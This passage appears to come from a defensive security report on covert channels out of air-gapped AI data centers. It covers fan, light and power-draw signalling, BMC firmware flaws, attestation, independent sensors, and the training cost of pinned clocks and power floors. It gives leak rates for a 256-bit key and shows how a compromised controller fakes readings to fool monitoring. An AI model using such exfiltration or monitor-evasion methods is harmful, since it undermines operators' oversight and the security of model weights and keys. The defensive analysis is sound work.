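|---|---|---|
| 65 joules (GB300) | 15 bits per second | 17 seconds |
| 400 joules (Vera Rubin) | 2.5 bits per second | 1.7 minutes |
| 10,000 joules (minimum for the ramp limit that Jensen's group used) | 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes |
| 111,000 joules | 0.009 bits per second | 7.9 hours |

The last row matches the limit that Gligor's reasoning implies for a key used for eight hours. Meeting that limit requires 31 watt-hours of storage per GPU, or 2.2 kilowatt-hours for a rack of 72, which an ordinary battery pack can hold.

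These rates assume lossless storage and a controller designed only to hide the load. Smoothing controllers for the grid follow the load gradually, so each change leaves a trace that fades over seconds, and they could leak more than the bound allows. A controller built purely for secrecy might hold the rack's draw flat for minutes and then jump to a new level, the kind of step that grid operators want storage to prevent. A design that both hid the load and avoided such steps would need more storage capacity, and the smart-meter studies do not calculate how much.

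## What happens if the management controller itself is compromised?

An attacker who takes over a server's BMC can undo most of its fan, light and power settings, then falsify the readings that would reveal the change. Protections built into the wiring keep working, and some settings in GPU or power-shelf firmware might survive.

### Why the BMC is a single point of failure

The BMC sets the fan speeds, passes on power caps and accepts or rejects commands from the host. It also collects the data used to check that these settings are working. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* lists temperature, power draw and fan speed among the readings a BMC gathers. If malware in the BMC varies the fan speed but reports a steady 9,000 revolutions per minute, any monitoring program that relies on the BMC will record the false reading.

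Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malware from the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own processor and firmware chip. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that a compromised BMC can stay compromised through a reinstall. Shutting the server down doesn't stop the malware either, because the BMC runs on standby power.

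The BMC can also give an attacker access to the main system, or host. NVIDIA's security researchers studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. They found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks. From the BMC, they opened a command line on the host without a host password and read its unencrypted disk. An attacker in the same position could steal a secret from the host and send it out through the fans. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI.

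### Flaws and attacks before 2026

In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx firmware that lets an attacker bypass the management controller's login. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and an attacker could use it to control the server remotely, install malware and tamper with firmware. The attack works over the network or from the server itself, through its internal Redfish connection to the controller. The internal route matters more behind an air gap, because planted code is already running on the server. Disabling the internal connection should block that route.

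On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's record lists a deadline of July 16, 2025, for operators to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product.

Before installing a firmware update, a Supermicro BMC verifies the manufacturer's digital signature, but researchers at the security company Binarly got malicious firmware past this check. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Ivanov (2025) reported that Binarly had bypassed it and had found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Binarly bypassed the next fixes too. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) confirmed that the versions released in January 2026 solved the problem.

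To install the malicious firmware, an attacker must have BMC administrator rights or trick an administrator into doing it. As of September 2025, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed no known exploitation of CVE-2025-7937, one of these flaws.

Attackers have also planted malware in working BMCs. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's iLO 4 controllers. When administrators tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed showed them a fake update and a false version number, according to The Record. The attackers used it to wipe disks.

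In an advisory that BugZero (2022) reproduces, HPE traces the infection to a flaw it had patched in 2017 and says the newer iLO 5 is not affected. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* argues that iLO 5 servers could still be at risk if an attacker can reinstall an older, vulnerable version of the firmware.

There appears to be no published case of a BMC implant sending data through fans, lights or power draw. But iLOBleed shows that attackers have already made a BMC give false information to its administrators.

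NVIDIA's HGX systems have a second management controller, the HMC, on the board that holds the GPUs. It could limit the damage from a compromised BMC, but NVIDIA has fixed flaws that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. One flaw affected Hopper boards with eight GPUs. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes another, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2025, in the GB200, GB300 and B300. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that NVIDIA also fixed a less serious flaw in the firmware that starts a Hopper GPU.

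### New flaws in 2026

In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) at two hacker conferences. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most of them unpatched at the time. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC and controllers from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws that could give* reports that the affected products include NVIDIA systems based on OpenBMC.

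On September 15, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. OpenBMC's allowlist restricts only commands that arrive from the host, so it would not stop an attacker who gains access over the management network.

Moore also scanned 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks and found that nearly 29 percent had at least one critical vulnerability. An air-gapped site could have the same problem if staff assume that isolation makes updates less urgent.

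A 2026 flaw in IBM's OpenBMC firmware undermines the practice of giving monitoring software a read-only BMC account. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* explains that read-only users could make themselves administrators. A more serious flaw in Cisco's controllers let an attacker without an account change the administrator's password, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*.

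| Flaw | Affected products | Access gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI MegaRAC SPx | Control of the BMC without a login | Update from the server maker |
| CVE-2025-7937 | Supermicro X12STW-F | Malicious BMC firmware | Version 01.08.08, after an earlier fix failed |
| CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro X13SEM-F | Malicious BMC firmware, even with the root of trust on | Version 01.06.10, after an earlier fix failed |
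| CVE-2024-0114 | NVIDIA Hopper HGX with 8 GPUs | From BMC administrator to HMC administrator | Latest HGX software |
| CVE-2025-23337 | NVIDIA GB200, GB300 and B300 | From BMC administrator to HMC administrator | September 2025 update |
| CVE-2026-7868 | IBM Power servers with OpenBMC | From read-only user to administrator | FW1110.30 or newer on Power11 |

### What a subverted BMC could undo

| Protection | Where it operates | What a subverted BMC could do |
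|---|---|---|
| Fixed server fan speed | BMC | Change the speed directly |
| Identification light | BMC | Blink it |
| Block on host commands | BMC | Remove it |
| Server power cap | BMC | Raise, lower or remove it |
| GPU power cap and smoothing profile | GPU firmware | Probably change them through ordinary management commands |
| Locked GPU clock | GPU firmware | Force a slowdown, or take over the host and unlock it |
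| Locks on processor power limits | Processor | Restart the server with different BIOS settings |
| Capacitors in the power shelf | Power shelf | Probably nothing, unless the shelf accepts its commands |
| Line filter, or tape over a light | Physical parts | Nothing |

The greatest loss when the management controller is compromised is the fan lock. With a locked fan curve, planted code can change fan speed only by heating the processor, so leaking a 256-bit key takes almost three hours. A compromised controller can set fan speed directly, which cuts the time to about two minutes.

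The GPU's firmware continues to apply a power floor or clock limit if the BMC crashes. An attacker who controls the BMC could change these settings, however, because operators can change smoothing profiles over the management network, and on many servers those commands pass through the BMC. The GPU cannot easily distinguish an administrator's commands from those sent by malware in the BMC. The settings would survive such an attack only if the GPU required separate authorization for changes or refused them until its next restart.

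Limits that no administrator can change, such as the GB200's maximum power floor, should last longer, because an attacker would have to replace or exploit the GPU's own firmware to get around them. However, these limits were not designed to hide a signal.

Power shelves usually have their own controllers, and their capacitors respond to changes in voltage and current without instructions from a server. A subverted BMC in one server should therefore have little effect on the shelf. This may not hold if the shelf accepts commands from the same management network, so an operator should ask the manufacturer which of the shelf's settings are writable.

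### Signed firmware and the hardware root of trust

To sign firmware, the manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and encodes it with a private key. The BMC checks the result with the matching public key. Any change to the file changes the hash, so malicious firmware should fail the check.

Supermicro's flaws show how signature checks can fail even when nobody steals the private key. The signature method worked, but the software around it could check the wrong data. Ivanov also found that Supermicro kept the same signing keys after the final fix. Old, vulnerable versions therefore still have valid signatures, and only other checks stop an attacker from reinstalling them. On one of the two boards, the fix runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass it.

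A hardware root of trust, a small piece of code or circuitry that an attacker cannot rewrite, extends the protection to every startup. When the BMC powers on, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That piece checks the next, and so on until the whole system has loaded. Malware that has altered the firmware chip should then fail to start.

iLO 4 had no hardware root of trust, which helped iLOBleed persist. Even with one, a mistake at any later step can break the chain. CVE-2025-6198 let malicious firmware run on Supermicro boards with the root of trust turned on. Ivanov still advises operators to enable the feature wherever the hardware supports it, because it blocks simpler attacks.

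### What remote attestation confirms

With remote attestation, another computer can check which firmware a BMC started:

1. As the BMC starts, each stage records the hash of the next one in a protected chip.
2. The checking computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware.

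The random number stops malware from replaying an old answer. Malware like iLOBleed can display any version number, but it cannot produce a valid signature for firmware that did not start.

Attestation can confirm which code started but cannot rule out flaws in that code. All 18 flaws that NVIDIA found were in AMI's genuine firmware, which would match an approved hash. A BMC with the MegaRAC flaw would have passed attestation in 2024, before anyone knew about the flaw, and would still pass today if the operator never removed the old version from the approved list.

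An attacker can also exploit a flaw after startup to run malware that exists only in the BMC's memory. The recorded hashes stay the same, so the next check succeeds. Restarting the BMC usually clears this malware, but the attacker can return through the same flaw. A correct hash also doesn't show that the fans are at a fixed speed, unless the system measures its settings as well.

An air-gapped site needs its own verifier and a way to import new approved hashes. The verifier becomes a valuable target, since an attacker who controls it can approve any firmware.

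### Recovering a BMC

NIST SP 800-193, published in 2018, gives manufacturers guidelines for protecting a computer's firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and restoring a good copy. The guidelines also cover critical data, which can include configuration settings.

Recovery works only if a known-good copy of the firmware is stored where the BMC cannot change it. A separate security chip can compare the active firmware with this copy and restore the copy if the check fails. The copy also has to be recent, because restoring an old version removes the malware but may bring back the flaw that let it in. After a recovery, an operator should install the latest update and replace the BMC's passwords and keys before reconnecting it.

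Without automatic recovery, a technician may have to rewrite the firmware chip by hand. At half an hour per server, 12,500 servers would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of work for one person. For one suspicious server, replacing the motherboard may be simpler and safer.

### The limits of a separate management network

NVIDIA and runZero recommend putting BMCs on an isolated management network. This stops most machines from reaching a BMC's login page, but an attacker can sometimes get around the isolation.

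The MegaRAC flaw lets code on the host attack the BMC without using the management network. Kerner describes another weakness in servers whose host and BMC share one physical network port. A BMC whose configuration resets may join whatever network that port is connected to. Dedicated management ports avoid this problem.

Attackers can also reach the BMC through software that has legitimate access to the management network. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that sets up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could send raw commands to that server's BMC, even if the operator had isolated the management network correctly.

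An attacker who takes over one BMC may be able to reach the others through the management network. Network switches can block traffic between BMCs and allow each one to connect only to a few management computers. This protects the other servers but not the one already compromised.

### Hardware limits

The simplest hardware limits need no software. Black tape over a light works whatever the BMC does, and a passive line filter has no firmware to subvert. The fast battery stage in the prototype by Jensen and colleagues uses an analog circuit that works without the program that manages the stage's charge.

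Fan speed is harder to lock. Most server fans take their speed from a control wire, and many run at full speed if that wire is left unconnected. Leaving it unconnected would keep a compromised BMC from changing the speed, but it wastes power. If full speed adds 392 watts per server, as in the earlier example, 12,500 servers would draw another 4.9 megawatts, which costs about $4.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

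A small separate circuit could hold the fans at 80 percent of full speed instead, which would cut the extra electricity cost to about $1.6 million. It would need its own temperature switch to bring the fans to full speed in an emergency. Changes like these could void a warranty, and some servers report a fault or will not start when their fans do not respond.

No equally simple device can hold power draw constant. Fuses and circuit breakers limit how much current a server can draw, but they allow any variation below that limit.

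### Independent sensors

Operators can check a BMC's readings against other sources. GPUs report their own power draw and clock speed to the operating system, so a monitoring program can compare these with the BMC's figures with almost no overhead. The comparison fails if the attacker controls both the BMC and the host. It also doesn't help with fan speeds, which most operating systems get from the BMC.

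Air temperature offers a rough check on the fans. If a server draws 10 kilowatts and moves half a cubic meter of air per second, the air warms by about 17 °C on its way through. If the airflow falls by 20 percent, the rise grows to about 21 °C, a difference that a cheap sensor can detect. A 1 percent change in airflow alters the rise by less than 0.2 °C, so the *SpiralSpy* signal could easily escape notice.

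Counting a fan's rotations is much more precise. Many fans send two electrical pulses per turn, or 300 pulses a second at 9,000 revolutions per minute. Counting for half a second can reveal a speed change of about 0.7 percent, which is precise enough to catch the changes that Li's radar could read. The counter should record the highest and lowest speeds, because a one-minute average would hide a message sent by changing the speed several times a second.

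A current sensor cannot replace the rotation counter. Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so a 1 percent change in speed alters the power of fans drawing 108 watts by about 3 watts, far too little to stand out in a server drawing 10 kilowatts. Current sensors are more useful for checking power caps and smoothing, but a meter that reports one average per second would still miss a signal as fast as *PowerHammer*'s.

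The sensors need protection as well. Many rack power strips have built-in meters with their own firmware, and runZero's search for potentially vulnerable equipment includes Raritan power devices. A precise fan or current sensor is also the receiver an attacker wants inside the building. Sensors are safer on their own isolated network, where they send only alarms and keep detailed readings local.

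Hardware would be a small part of the cost. If a sensor cost $100 per server to buy and install, equipping 12,500 servers would cost $1.25 million. The 100,000 GPUs in those servers would cost about $5 billion, based on an estimated $3.7 million per 72-GPU rack. False alarms could be more expensive. If each sensor raised one false alarm a year, staff would have to investigate about 34 a day.

Checking a random sample with portable sensors would be cheaper, and it works well against widespread malware. If an attacker controls n percent of the BMCs and staff test k servers, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised server is roughly:

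1 − (1 − n/100)^k

If 1 percent of BMCs are compromised, testing 300 servers gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one of 12,500 servers is compromised, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. Malware could also stop signaling during the test, since many BMCs can detect when someone opens the case. Permanent sensors therefore make more sense than occasional checks for the few servers that handle encryption keys.

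## What do these settings cost in a large synchronous training run?

Running fans at a constant speed and adding energy storage to racks cost money but barely affect training speed. Clock and power settings are riskier, because slowing a single GPU can slow the whole job. If each of 10,000 GPUs runs at its own random clock speed within 5 percent of normal, the job runs almost 5 percent slower. Running them all at one well-chosen speed may barely slow the job.

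### Why the slowest GPU sets the pace

In synchronous training, no GPU can finish an exchange of results until every other GPU in its group has contributed. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, timed about 300,000 of these exchanges while training four language models on NVIDIA GPUs. GPUs doing identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU server, waiting could take up nearly 40 percent of the communication time. A faster network would not shorten this wait, because the late GPUs have not sent their results yet.

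In many jobs, GPUs must exchange data in every layer of the model as well as at the end of each step, because a common method called tensor parallelism splits each large calculation among the GPUs in a server.

Larger jobs wait longer for their slowest GPU, because they are more likely to include a very slow one. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports step times from a Meta training run on more than 64,000 GPUs. The median step took 19.3 seconds, but one in 20 took at least 21.6 seconds, 12 percent longer.

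### What random clocks cost

Suppose each GPU draws its own clock offset, anywhere from 5 percent below normal to 5 percent above, and keeps it for a whole step. The offsets average zero, but the job has to wait for the lowest one. With n GPUs, its expected value is:

lowest offset = −5% × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With 10,000 GPUs, the slowest clock is on average 4.999 percent below nominal. If the GPUs calculate throughout the step, the step takes 1 ÷ 0.95 times as long, or 5.3 percent longer, and throughput falls by 5 percent. Even a job on eight GPUs loses 3.9 percent of its throughput.

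If the GPUs redraw their offsets during the step, high and low values partly cancel. With 100 draws per step, the slowest of 10,000 GPUs falls about 1.1 percent behind, and with 1,000 draws it falls about 0.35 percent behind.

This works only if the GPUs redraw their offsets many times between exchanges. If eight GPUs exchange results in every layer and each keeps its offset for at least one layer, the others wait for the slowest at every exchange. The job then loses at least 3.9 percent, however many draws fit into the whole step. Faster redrawing may not be practical. *PACER*, a study of AMD GPUs by Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), reports that GPU firmware typically adjusts clocks only every one to a few milliseconds.

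A shared offset avoids the waiting. If all GPUs speed up and slow down together, the job loses only the average offset, which is close to zero if the clock can rise as often as it falls. Many GPUs already run as fast as their power and temperature limits allow, so their offsets could only go down, from 0 to −10 percent:

| Offset | Speed lost if clocks can rise and fall | Speed lost if clocks can only fall |
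|---|---|---|
| Separate for each GPU, held for a whole step | 5% | 10% |
| Separate, redrawn 100 times between exchanges | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Shared by all GPUs | 0.1% | 5% |

The settings that slow training less also hide less. Giving each GPU a separate clock offset changes its power by up to about 15 percent if voltage changes in proportion to frequency, which adds noise at that server's cable. However, 10,000 separate offsets largely cancel out at the feed for the whole hall. Redrawing the offsets rapidly protects throughput because they average out over time, but a receiver that spends a second on each bit averages out the same noise.

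Shared offsets add up to full strength at the hall's power feed. But every server then carries the same pattern, so an attacker with sensors on two servers could subtract one reading from the other to cancel it out. None of these options hides a GPU's switch between idle and busy.

### How much GPUs already differ

GPUs of the same model vary in speed even without random clocks. Golden and colleagues ran identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs and found differences of 1.6 to 14 percent, depending on the hardware and the data center. Repeating the same calculation on one GPU gave differences of 1 to 6.5 percent. In one test, temperature limits caused 76 percent of the clock changes.

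Heat can slow a GPU. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), which describes straggler problems in Amazon's training clusters, reports that one GPU's clock fell 29 percent, from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz, as it warmed from 50 to 77 °C. Fans that always run fast enough for the heaviest load could prevent some of these slowdowns, which would offset part of the cost of running them that way.

One slow GPU can delay a large job. When Golden and colleagues set one GPU to 1,200 megahertz and left the others at normal speed, the slowest steps took 7 to 18 percent longer, depending on which part of the model that GPU handled. A faulty clock setting on one machine could therefore slow training more than a moderate limit on every machine.

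Studies disagree about whether the same GPU is always the slowest. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) found that one GPU was slowest in its group in 98 percent of iterations, but in tests by Devraj and colleagues the slowest GPU kept changing. This matters because pinning clocks can even out lasting differences between chips but not every momentary delay.

Clocks also cause only part of the problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which stragglers affected 42.5 percent of training jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of GPU hours. The main causes were uneven division of work and pauses in the software.

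### How throughput responds to power limits

Meta first limited each GB200 in its 150-megawatt data center to 960 watts, 80 percent of its TDP, and later raised the limit to 1,020 watts. Ardestani and colleagues found that the extra 6 percent of power improved performance by 2 to 3 percent. Around that level, 1 percent more power therefore improves performance by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

Their simulations of lower limits gave similar results:

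| Power limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | Total for a site with a fixed power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 watts | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 watts | 95% | 109% |
| 900 watts | 88% | 106% |

The total rises because lower limits leave power for more GPUs, which helps only if the operator can buy and install them. At a site with a fixed number of GPUs, a lower limit only reduces the total.

Power limits should also be the same on every GPU. Suppose a job on 1,000 GPUs has to cut its power draw by 10 kilowatts. Taking 10 watts from each GPU would slow the job by about 0.25 percent, if the slowdown grows linearly as the limit drops from 1,200 to 1,000 watts. Taking 200 watts from each of 50 GPUs would save the same power but slow those GPUs by 5 percent, and the other 950 would have to wait for them.

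A power cap cannot replace a locked clock. It has no effect until the GPU's draw reaches it, so on lighter work the clock stays at its default speed (*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, 2026).

### When a pinned clock costs little

Pinning clocks reduces throughput least when the fast GPUs would otherwise be waiting. In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained language models on servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Clock speeds within one server differed by about 6 percent, mostly because some GPUs ran hotter. Reducing power to the faster GPUs saved 4 percent of the server's GPU power with almost no loss of throughput. Moving power from the fast GPUs to the slow ones raised throughput by 3 percent. They adjusted power caps and did not lock clocks, but they concluded that aligning the GPUs' clock speeds solves the problem. Setting a common clock near the slowest GPU's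 speed should therefore reduce throughput only slightly.

Pinning the clocks also slows the work very little when a GPU is waiting for its memory or the network, because a faster clock would hardly help. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a controller that tries different clock speeds and then locks the clocks. The tests used H100s for reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. In three runs that ended with fixed clocks, energy per token fell by 4.6 to 22.4 percent compared with the normal clock control. Throughput fell by about 1.6 percent in two runs and rose by 5 percent in the third.

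The controller keeps monitoring throughput after it locks the clocks, and in one case it later lowered the training clock from 1,065 to 1,005 megahertz. These adjustments save energy, but planted code could slowly influence the clock by delaying the job. For security, the operator could use the controller to find a good clock speed and then turn the controller off.

A fixed clock also suits server CPUs. Liu and colleagues found that it can make training faster and steadier, because CPUs load the data and coordinate the GPUs. Poor clock settings and too few CPU cores assigned to a job could together reduce throughput by up to 15 percent.

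An operator who locks the memory clock to close a covert channel may slow training by choosing the highest setting. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training on NVIDIA GH200 chips, whose power limit covers both memory and computation. Lowering the memory clock left more power for computation, and training sped up.

### When a pinned clock forfeits speed

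A clock set too low slows any job that depends mainly on calculation. Devraj and colleagues locked the clocks of four A100s at several speeds while training a model with 8 billion parameters. Locking reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for each other but did not eliminate it. The lowest clock speeds reduced waiting the most but slowed training by up to 14 percent.

In an extreme case, a GB200 lost almost half its speed. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) tested scientific calculations with a measurement tool that locks the clock at 1.094 gigahertz, compared with a boost speed of 2.062 gigahertz. The calculations took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long, nearly as much as the difference in clock speed predicts. Nobody would choose that speed for training, but a tool's default setting could impose it by accident.

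Every GPU must also be able to hold the pinned clock speed. Golden and colleagues found average clocks from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz across 286,212 fully busy H100s. Pinning them all at the slowest GPU's speed would waste much of the fleet's potential speed, so an operator should first repair or remove the unusually slow ones.

### Why a clock cap can speed up a GPU

Under some conditions, a GPU runs faster with a lower maximum clock. Jain and colleagues explain how this happens on the AMD MI300X:

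1. The GPU runs a light calculation, and its firmware raises the clock.
2. A heavy calculation starts before the firmware can react, and power jumps above the TDP.
3. A protective circuit cuts the clock sharply, and the heavy calculation slows down.

A cap stops the clock from rising too far in the first step. Jain and colleagues tested this on inference by measuring how long a model took to read a prompt and produce the first word of its answer. With caps matched to prompt length, the typical wait fell by 9 to 12 percent for a 405-billion-parameter model and by 4 to 5 percent for a 128-billion-parameter one. It fell by at most 1.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, which runs many small calculations that need less power. The caps also made the duration of each calculation more consistent.

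Training a model produced a similar pattern of power peaks, but Jain and colleagues did not test whether a cap speeds up training.

When a hardware control stopped power from ever exceeding the TDP, performance fell by an average of 28 percent across several models, and one model took 26 percent longer to produce its first word. Allowing peaks of 20 to 30 percent above the TDP avoided almost all of this loss. An operator who wants perfectly flat power should therefore expect to lose much more performance than one who accepts short peaks.

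### The bill for 100 megawatts

A site with 100,000 GPUs that draw an average of 1,000 watts each would draw 100 megawatts in total. It would use 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, which costs about $88 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware would cost about $5.1 billion, or about $1 billion a year over five years, so losing 1 percent of throughput would waste about $10 million of hardware a year.

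The table compares each setting with the same site running normally. Energy figures cover the amount of training the site would normally do in a year.

| Setting | Throughput | Energy | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans at a constant 80% of full speed instead of 60% | No loss if the site has spare power, otherwise 0.6 to 0.9% (estimated) | 16 GWh more (estimated) | None |
| Pinned clocks, well chosen | From a 1.6% loss to a 5% gain (measured in reinforcement learning) | 40 to 200 GWh less (estimated from the same tests) | None |
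| Pinned clocks, too low | Up to 14% loss (measured on four GPUs) | No comparable figure | None |
| Separate random clocks within 5%, held for a step | 5% loss (estimated) | Up to 46 GWh more (estimated) | None |
| Power floor at 90% of TDP | No published figure | 92 GWh more (simulated) | None on GB200s, but extra wear |
| Rack storage | No loss expected (estimated) | Some conversion losses, no published figure | $50 million to $64 million (estimated from a prototype's cost) |
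| Maya-style power mask | 32% loss or more (estimated from CPU tests) | 38 GWh more (estimated from CPU tests) | None |

The fan figures extend the earlier air-cooled server example to the whole site, where the fans would use another 1.85 megawatts. At a site with no spare power, the GPUs would have to draw that much less, and the lost throughput would be worth $6 million to $9 million a year.

Liquid cooling reduces the extra power needed to hold fans at a constant speed. Ardestani and colleagues budget 289 watts for the fans in a rack of 36 GPUs, about 8 watts per GPU. Running them at 80 instead of 60 percent of full speed would add about 1.1 megawatts across the site. The separate cooling units beside Meta's racks use more power than these fans, so holding the units' fans constant as well would increase the extra power.

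The high power floor costs about $9 million a year in electricity, roughly as much as losing 1 percent of throughput. It raises the GPUs' average power draw but not their peak, so a site built to supply the peak would not need a larger power supply. If a site stays within its limits only because the draw dips, its operators might have to lower the GPUs' power caps.

Rack storage costs $10 million to $13 million a year if it lasts five years, close to the cost of the floor's electricity. The low estimate is based on 142 megawatts of rack power, because GPUs use about 70 percent of a rack's power. The high estimate uses the prototype's estimated share of a GB200 rack's cost. Neither estimate includes installation. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) warns that storage inside racks also adds new ways for the racks to fail. One failed job could cost more than the equipment saves, so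 an operator would need to test the storage thoroughly.

The mask is by far the most expensive option. Maya made CPU programs take 47 percent longer, which is a 32 percent loss of throughput. The same loss on GPUs would waste about $330 million of hardware a year. The loss would be larger if each GPU followed its own mask, because GPUs would have to wait for the slowest in their group. If the mask let each GPU run at any speed between 40 and 100 percent, with an average of 70, the slowest in a group of eight would average about 47 percent. To avoid this, all GPUs in a job would need to follow the same mask, which would again let an attacker with two sensors subtract it. These figures come from applying CPU results to GPUs, so the true cost could be very different.

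### Costs the grid already covers

If a utility requires a site to smooth its power, the operator has to pay for a power floor, storage or smoothing software even if covert channels are not a concern. Any protection these provide against covert signals then adds no cost. The same is true of the capacitors built into every GB300 rack.

Only the costs beyond what the utility already requires would need a security justification. For example, if the utility accepts a power floor at 65 percent of TDP, raising it to 90 percent would use about 31 GWh more a year, at a cost of about $3 million. If the utility limits how quickly a site's power can change, the site may already need a large battery in each rack. At other sites, the full $50 million or more for batteries would be a security expense.

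Performance and energy savings can justify other settings. Operators may fix CPU clocks to make training run faster, pin GPU clocks to save electricity, or limit GPU power to fit more GPUs into a building. The values they choose may not be the ones that hide a signal best, but an operator usually gives up less by changing a fixed setting than by introducing one.

Constant fans, random clocks and power masks have little purpose besides security. Freezing power limits belongs in the same group because it can reduce throughput, a loss that is easy to overlook. Meta's Dimmer program lowers GPU power limits when a power panel nears its capacity and restores them later, so the site can safely run closer to its maximum. Ardestani and colleagues credit it with about 2 percent more throughput, worth about $20 million a year at the example site. Freezing the limits completely gives up that gain, but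 an operator can keep most of it by still allowing changes from the management network.
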